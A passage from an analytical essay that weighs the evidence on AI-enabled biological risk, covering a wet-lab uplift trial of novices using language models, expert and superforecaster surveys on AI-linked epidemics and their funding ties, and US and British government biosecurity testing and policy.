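The trial could have happened sooner. Open Philanthropy had suggested randomised trials of language models in a call for proposals, though its example was about programming. Righetti thinks the main obstacle was finding people who could run such a trial, since this one took four people more than a year but cost about as much as leading biology benchmarks. If he is right, the network helped mainly by providing people to run the trial.

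Righetti wants a trial about twice a year and recommends that Active Site run it. Active Site would obviously benefit, but there is a case for repeating the trial whoever runs it, because four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was under way.

### The forecast of epidemics

In July 2025, while the novices were still in the laboratory, a survey quantified the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) ran the survey, so Righetti had a leading role in both it and the laboratory trial.

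The 46 experts included faculty from top molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Twenty-seven said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only.

Survey respondents estimated how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on VCT. If the yearly risk stayed constant, such an epidemic would occur about once every 330 years at the lower estimate and about once every 67 years at the higher one.

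The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and stopped users from getting round the models' safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On those figures, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This is the experts' opinion, not a measurement, and people in the network had been recommending the same measures for years.

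The two higher figures are hard to reconcile. The median expert assigned a higher risk to a model doing well on a test than to half of all non-experts being able to make influenza, though the second is surely more dangerous. Medians from a small group can easily produce such inconsistencies, but this one is a reason to treat 1.5% as a rough expression of worry rather than a measurement.

Most respondents did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that o3 already could. Taken literally, the forecast meant that the higher risk already applied, at least until better safeguards arrived. But the experts may have imagined that a model able to pass the test would also be very useful in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues had given novices o3, and it helped them much less than people expected.

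### Asking experts in a field with one large funder

The survey has closer financial ties to Open Philanthropy than the trial does. Open Philanthropy first gave the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, $6,305,675 for research on forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists another $10,080,000, awarded in February 2025. Neither grant was specifically for the biology survey, but together they total about $16.4 million. Seth Donoughe and Jon Sanders of SecureBio co-wrote the study, as did Emily Soice, lead author of the paper on the MIT classroom exercise.

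A harder problem is that Open Philanthropy has also funded much of the field from which the institute recruited its experts. Even if every respondent answered honestly, without considering their next grant, the median would still partly reflect the funder's earlier choices about whom and what to fund. A survey can't show what the field would have believed with different funding.

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, an essay by a critic in the effective altruism community, raises the related problem of who chose to take part. The institute invited about 1,500 experts, but only 46 (3%) finished the survey. The invitation warned that it would take 5 to 15 hours, and people who already worry about AI and pandemics are more likely to give up that much time.

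A low response rate can greatly distort a panel. Suppose 100 of the 1,500 experts invited were very worried, and 20 of them answered, along with 26 of the other 1,400. Then 43% of the panel would be very worried, compared with 7% of those invited. Nobody knows whether this happened, and busy sceptics could also have taken part to correct the record.

The essay's author accepts that the sample was much less biased than the one in an earlier forecasting tournament, where 42% of the experts on catastrophic risks had been to an effective altruism meetup. The author prefers a 2026 survey that 13 of 25 invited specialists answered. The respondents were quite concerned about engineered pathogens, but slightly more concerned about natural ones. The survey's response rate is far better, but 13 people are too few to show what the whole profession thinks. The author puts Coefficient Giving's biosecurity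 grants at more than $290 million, and argues that the funder might be seriously misallocating money if its central concern is a fringe one.

Superforecasters don't make their careers in biosecurity, so their estimates are a partial check on the experts'. The two groups gave similar estimates in the 2025 survey, which counts against the idea that the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% simply reflects who pays the experts. They had agreed less in the earlier tournament. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biological risk experts generally gave higher chances of catastrophe and extinction than superforecasters did, except for catastrophes from natural pathogens.

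But superforecasters are less independent than they look. They probably read the same reports as everyone else and, sensibly, give some weight to what specialists think. If the network wrote most of those reports, its views could reach both groups.

Experts' funding and enthusiasm matter less when they have to predict something that researchers can soon check. The trial was a much better way to find out who was right than waiting to see whether an epidemic happens in 2028, because an epidemic is unlikely whether the probability is 0.3% or 1.5%.

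### How forecasters did on the trial

Active Site asked the institute to collect predictions before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were the median predictions for the share of novices who would finish all three core tasks:

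| Group | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, though they warn that the groups were small and the differences uncertain. Biosecurity experts ranked between the other two groups.

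That ranking depends on the question. Virologists were arguably closer on the size of the models' effect. Their medians imply that language models would increase novices' success by only a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Virologists greatly overestimated the novices mainly because they expected them to do so well without AI, which is surprising in people who know how hard the work is.

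Forecasters also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time counting accidents and any outbreak that did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the results. Sixty-five of them answered again three months later, after seeing them, and their median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

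The earlier panel forecast that the risk would rise to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. A model had already done so by the time of the new forecast, yet the new panel, answering a slightly broader question, gave a starting figure of 0.3%. The panels had different members, and some forecasters may have counted on the new safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the lower figure suggests that people worry more about a test result when they imagine it than after it has happened.

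The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold.

### What people made of the results

Both studies came too late to explain why Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025, and the forecast came out in the same month that OpenAI tightened its own. Developers continued to test for biological risk after the trial's results appeared in February 2026. This is consistent with their own rules, because a trial that tested 2025 models and produced wide uncertainty intervals can't rule out danger from a newer model.

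Righetti argued from the result that current risk was probably lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, and wrote that several people had lowered their estimates. But he thought the trial might understate what people could do with more practice or better tools. He advised companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to build. This seems sensible, though it means developers would keep building safeguards whatever the result of the next trial.

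Some people in the effective altruism community objected that novices were the wrong group to study because experts gain more from AI and are more likely to cause an extreme catastrophe. Righetti agrees that someone should test experts, but says such studies will be much harder to design. The objection has some force, but for years the main public warning was about people with little training. If the concern is now about experts, that is a different threat model and needs separate evidence.

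*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, called the trial and another study from the same month the most rigorous attempts so far to assess these risks experimentally. After seeing the trial's results, forecasters expected 7% of the model group to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Even at 11%, a repeat of the same size, with 77 people in the model group, could not reliably detect an improvement unless the internet group did much worse than before.

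## Government biology testing outside the network

The laboratory trial and the epidemic forecast both depended on people from the network. If government officials who took no philanthropic money also put biology near the top of their AI work, the network probably mattered less than its critics think. But Executive Order 14110 commissioned much of the American work, and RAND staff had sent the White House proposals for that order. The Trump administration revoked the order, so its priorities are a better test than those of the agencies that carried it out.

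### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

The US government employed specialists in biological threats long before chatbots existed. The anthrax letters arrived in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the next year. In 2006 it created BARDA, an agency in the health department, to develop vaccines and drugs against biological attacks and pandemics. Contractors such as Gryphon supplied some of the analysis. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax attack, which prompted much of this spending, was the work of an expert, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

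The letters also changed how scientists discussed risk, according to the preface of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. "Dual-use" had meant technology with civilian and military purposes. In 2004, more than ten years before Open Philanthropy made its first biosecurity grants, the Academies' research council redefined the term for biology as anything with both beneficial and harmful uses.

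In 2018 the National Academies published a framework for judging the dangers of synthetic biology. It has four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what defenders could do about it. Together they give an assessor a threat model, which includes the skills an attacker would need, a question AI developers later tried to answer by testing novices. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan scientist, chaired the study, according to a National Academies biography, and later co-chaired the one on AI.

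Given this history, the government would probably have asked about AI and biology eventually, even without the network's help. It is much harder to say when, or how high a priority biology would have been.

### Two reports that the order commissioned

Biden's order required the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could help people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with a particular focus on biological ones. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 24-page report. The office finished it in late April 2024 and published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

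Defense One (2024) reported that the office thought "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security regulations, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, including accidental ones. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted the office's warning that wide access to advanced AI might also improve attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct" attacks. These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements of uplift.

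The office's head told GZERO Media that it holds the department's specialist knowledge of CBRN threats and provides training, equipment and detection. But the order also required the department to consult AI companies, academics and outside model evaluators where appropriate. In early 2024 few people outside the network were evaluating models for biological risk, so some of the network's members may well have contributed.

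In the same interview, the office's head favoured a safe harbour for people in laboratories or companies who report something dangerous, even if they caused it by mistake. RAND's Jeff Alstott had included a safe harbour for AI companies in his six recommendations to the Senate. The similarity is slight and could easily be a coincidence, because regulators in many fields use safe harbours to encourage reporting.

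The second report came from the National Academies. The order directed the Pentagon to commission it, and the Pentagon and the National Academy of Sciences paid for it. Officials from the Pentagon and the National Security Council briefed the committee on what they wanted, according to a National Academies meeting agenda. The study's main concern, according to its National Academies page, was transmissible threats with "epidemic and pandemic-scale consequences". This is close to Open Philanthropy's focus on the worst case, though defence officials could have reached it on their own.

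The committee studied specialised biological tools, not chatbots, and asked what they add to an attacker's abilities. As the National Academies summary explains, it found that the answer depends on how complex the target is:

- Existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, but the harm would probably stay local.
- They might predict a few features related to how severe a disease is, but lacked the data to do this well for whole pathogens.
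- No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to.

AI also did little to remove the difficulty of physically making anything. The committee thought that better automated laboratories might change this.

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for particular datasets and assess new tools when those datasets appear. AI companies' safety policies similarly require stricter safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability. The committee chose data as an earlier trigger because a biological tool can't learn what nobody has measured. It also wanted the government to use AI to develop treatments and detect outbreaks. One member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biology was "neither so dire nor so utopian".

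Only a few people from the network took part. One of the twelve committee members, Gigi Kwik Gronvall, works at the Johns Hopkins health security center, which Open Philanthropy has funded heavily. Greg McKelvey of RAND, who later co-wrote its more alarming paper on AI models, was one of nine reviewers. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was one of fifteen people the committee thanked for contributing to its first information-gathering meeting. Most of the others came from universities, government laboratories and companies. With this membership, the committee could have overruled the network's views, and its conclusions were less alarming than most of what the network had published.

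Part of the committee's reassurance, its flat statement about new viruses, no longer holds. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published an experiment in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses, according to Washington Post reporting carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and designing one that infects people may be much harder.

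### Los Alamos and OpenAI

In July 2024 Los Alamos, a US energy department laboratory, announced a study with OpenAI. Both partners cited the executive order, which gave the department's laboratories a role in evaluating AI models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said the study would be the first test in a working biology laboratory of models that handle images and speech. OpenAI (2024) said it wanted to do this after its written trial with Gryphon because someone may be able to describe a technique correctly but be unable to perform it.

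The study released in December 2025 was much smaller than those announcements suggested. OpenAI had promised to test both experts and novices, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports on ten Los Alamos employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, they tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more.

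| Result | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Finished, and a chemical test found the product | 3 | 2 |

The first row looks impressive, but four people finished first time, and chance alone could have put most of them in one group. If ChatGPT had made no difference, the probability that at least three of the four would be in the ChatGPT group is:

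(10 × 5 + 5 × 1) / 210 = 26%

There are 210 ways to choose four people from ten, and 55 of them include three or four people from the ChatGPT group. The advantage shrinks to one person by the last row. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the figures don't show what novices could do unaided.

The researchers accepted that they had too few people for a statistically significant result, and they learned more from watching them work. In early sessions with the voice and video version, ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A later model, used in the study itself, seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down. The team suggested that developers could make misuse harder by having models refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment.

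More questionably, the researchers argued that formal hypothesis testing doesn't suit uplift studies because people and circumstances vary too much. Variation is a good reason to recruit more people, as Active Site did, and to record how they fail. But a study that only describes how AI helps can't show that AI doesn't help, so its results could never reassure anyone.

Los Alamos paid for the work from its own research fund, and OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. No philanthropic funder was involved, but the laboratory's publicity still overstated the evidence. In July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) announced that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Five months later the researchers claimed only that their results were consistent with uplift. This is the same kind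 of overstatement that 1a3orn found in the network's papers, so it can occur without philanthropic funding.

The network's ideas had still reached the researchers in New Mexico. They had in mind isolated, unskilled attackers, much like those Kevin Esvelt described. To explain why they wanted to test practical skill, they cited an earlier report by the RAND team behind the 2024 study. They published almost eleven months after Trump revoked the order, so they evidently thought the question worth pursuing without it.

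### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain is a useful comparison because its government set up a taxpayer-funded AI testing body at about the same time as Biden's order, but not in response to it. The AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 and since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported early results on models' knowledge of chemistry and biology in May 2024.

The institute's staff are harder to separate from the network. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI and co-founded GovAI, which published the policy paper that 1a3orn audited. A government that needs people who can test advanced models will naturally hire from AI companies and AI safety organisations, because few others have done the work. The institute's interest in biology is therefore good evidence that the British government took the risk seriously, but weak evidence that it reached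 this view independently.

### Biology in Trump's AI Action Plan

Trump's officials had no reason to protect the network's priorities. Ted Cruz, a Republican ally in the Senate, had attacked Open Philanthropy and RAND by name. The administration was also willing to remove subjects it disliked. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told NIST, the government's standards agency, to cut misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

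The Plan still covers biology, in a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity". It warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). The administration wanted every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which was stronger than Biden's approach. It also wanted suppliers to share data that could reveal malicious customers.

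The Plan also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing centre, to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. CAISI is to do this with agencies that have "relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks", where the E stands for explosives. That wording doesn't single out biology, but CAISI's own remit is more specific. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to a briefing paper for a hearing on the Plan (House Science Committee, 2026). Lutnick had created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming and reorganising Biden's AI Safety Institute.

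This is the best evidence that concern about AI and biology did not depend on the network's political allies. But organisations in the network had also asked for these measures. In March 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) sent the administration its recommendations under a heading that called biosecurity "a Good Investment for National Security and the Market", language likely to appeal to Republicans. NTI put stronger DNA screening first on its own list. After the Plan came out, *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written by Melissa Hopkins and published by the center, reported that the Plan included several of the center's main recommendations.

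The match was only partial:

| What the Johns Hopkins center wanted | What the administration put in the Plan |
|---|---|
| Compulsory DNA screening for buyers with federal money | The same, with enforcement |
| Data sharing between DNA suppliers | Talks to develop a way of doing it |
| Priority for biosecurity at CAISI | Biology alongside chemical, nuclear and cyber risks |
| Tests that concentrate on pandemics | No ranking of biological risks |
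| Training for people who know both AI and biology | Recruitment of AI researchers |

Hopkins's guide makes biology look more prominent than it is, because her paraphrase of the sentence about CAISI replaces "CBRNE and cyber risks" with "biological risks". But she also argued for limiting the number of tests. AI companies were already running many costly biology evaluations, she wrote, and CAISI should not copy them, because a long list could draw attention to less serious risks.

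A match like this doesn't show whether the center persuaded the administration or asked for something it already wanted. The history of the screening rule suggests some of both. Hopkins traces the Plan's wording to an order on biological research that Trump signed in May 2025, which renewed the funding condition in Biden's revoked order. Officials therefore had a ready-made measure, which RAND had helped promote.

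Trump's officials also had their own reasons to focus on biology. The administration has embraced the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which gives it a strong reason to want tighter control of dangerous research, regardless of AI. By July 2025, Anthropic had also tightened its safeguards because of biological risks, and OpenAI had just done the same or was about to. Dropping the subject would have meant ignoring warnings from American companies that the administration wanted to help.

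In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and specialists from across government can take part in the evaluations. The announcement doesn't break the evaluations down by subject, so the number devoted to biology is unknown. CAISI has also given SecureBio a contract, so some of the government's biology testing comes from inside the network.

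### Fewer federal experts

The Trump administration kept biology in its plans but lost many of the people who could carry them out. By the end of Biden's term, up to 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026. After Trump returned, the team shrank rapidly, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The White House removed all the staff of its pandemic office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. It also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council, and reorganisations broke up parts of the homeland security department that dealt with biological threats.

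The former officials spoke anonymously, and people who have left a team may exaggerate how badly it is managing without them. But the White House didn't dispute the staffing figures when asked. It said that Biden's screening policy had been inadequate despite all the staff who worked on it, and that the administration was writing a stronger one. Trump had ordered the revision to be finished by August 2025, but a year later it had still not appeared. The administration had so far delivered less than Biden on screening, the biology measure that the Plan describes most fully.

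The cuts have given outsiders a chance to gain influence, since a lone specialist can have a lot of it in an office where nobody else knows the subject. The White House's small, changing group of replacements included a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience of the field, and a junior fellow without a security clearance. RAND is one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in this field, though it isn't known who paid the part-timer or what they worked on.

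Advice is only useful to a funder if officials can act on it. The Johns Hopkins center and NTI both wanted the new screening framework, and the staff shortage is one likely reason they don't have it. A larger federal team would have been better able both to challenge their proposals and to turn them into rules. The cuts probably gave the network a bigger share of the remaining expertise but made its policies less likely to be carried out.

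AI companies may have gained more than philanthropists. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biological defence at its headquarters in July 2025. The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, cited a person familiar with a series of briefings on biological risk that the company held with the White House and half a dozen agencies in summer 2026. Officials who lack their own specialists have to rely more on a company's account of how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work.

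Private biosecurity funding is still much too small to replace the government's. Coefficient Giving's expected biosecurity grants for 2026 are about a thirtieth of what the US government planned to spend in 2019. Federal spending peaked in 2024 and fell only slightly in Trump's first year back in office, according to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, but he has proposed further cuts. If those cuts happen, private funders will matter more for research and training, where a few million dollars can keep a team together, but they can't make a DNA supplier screen its customers or require an AI company to hand over a model for testing.
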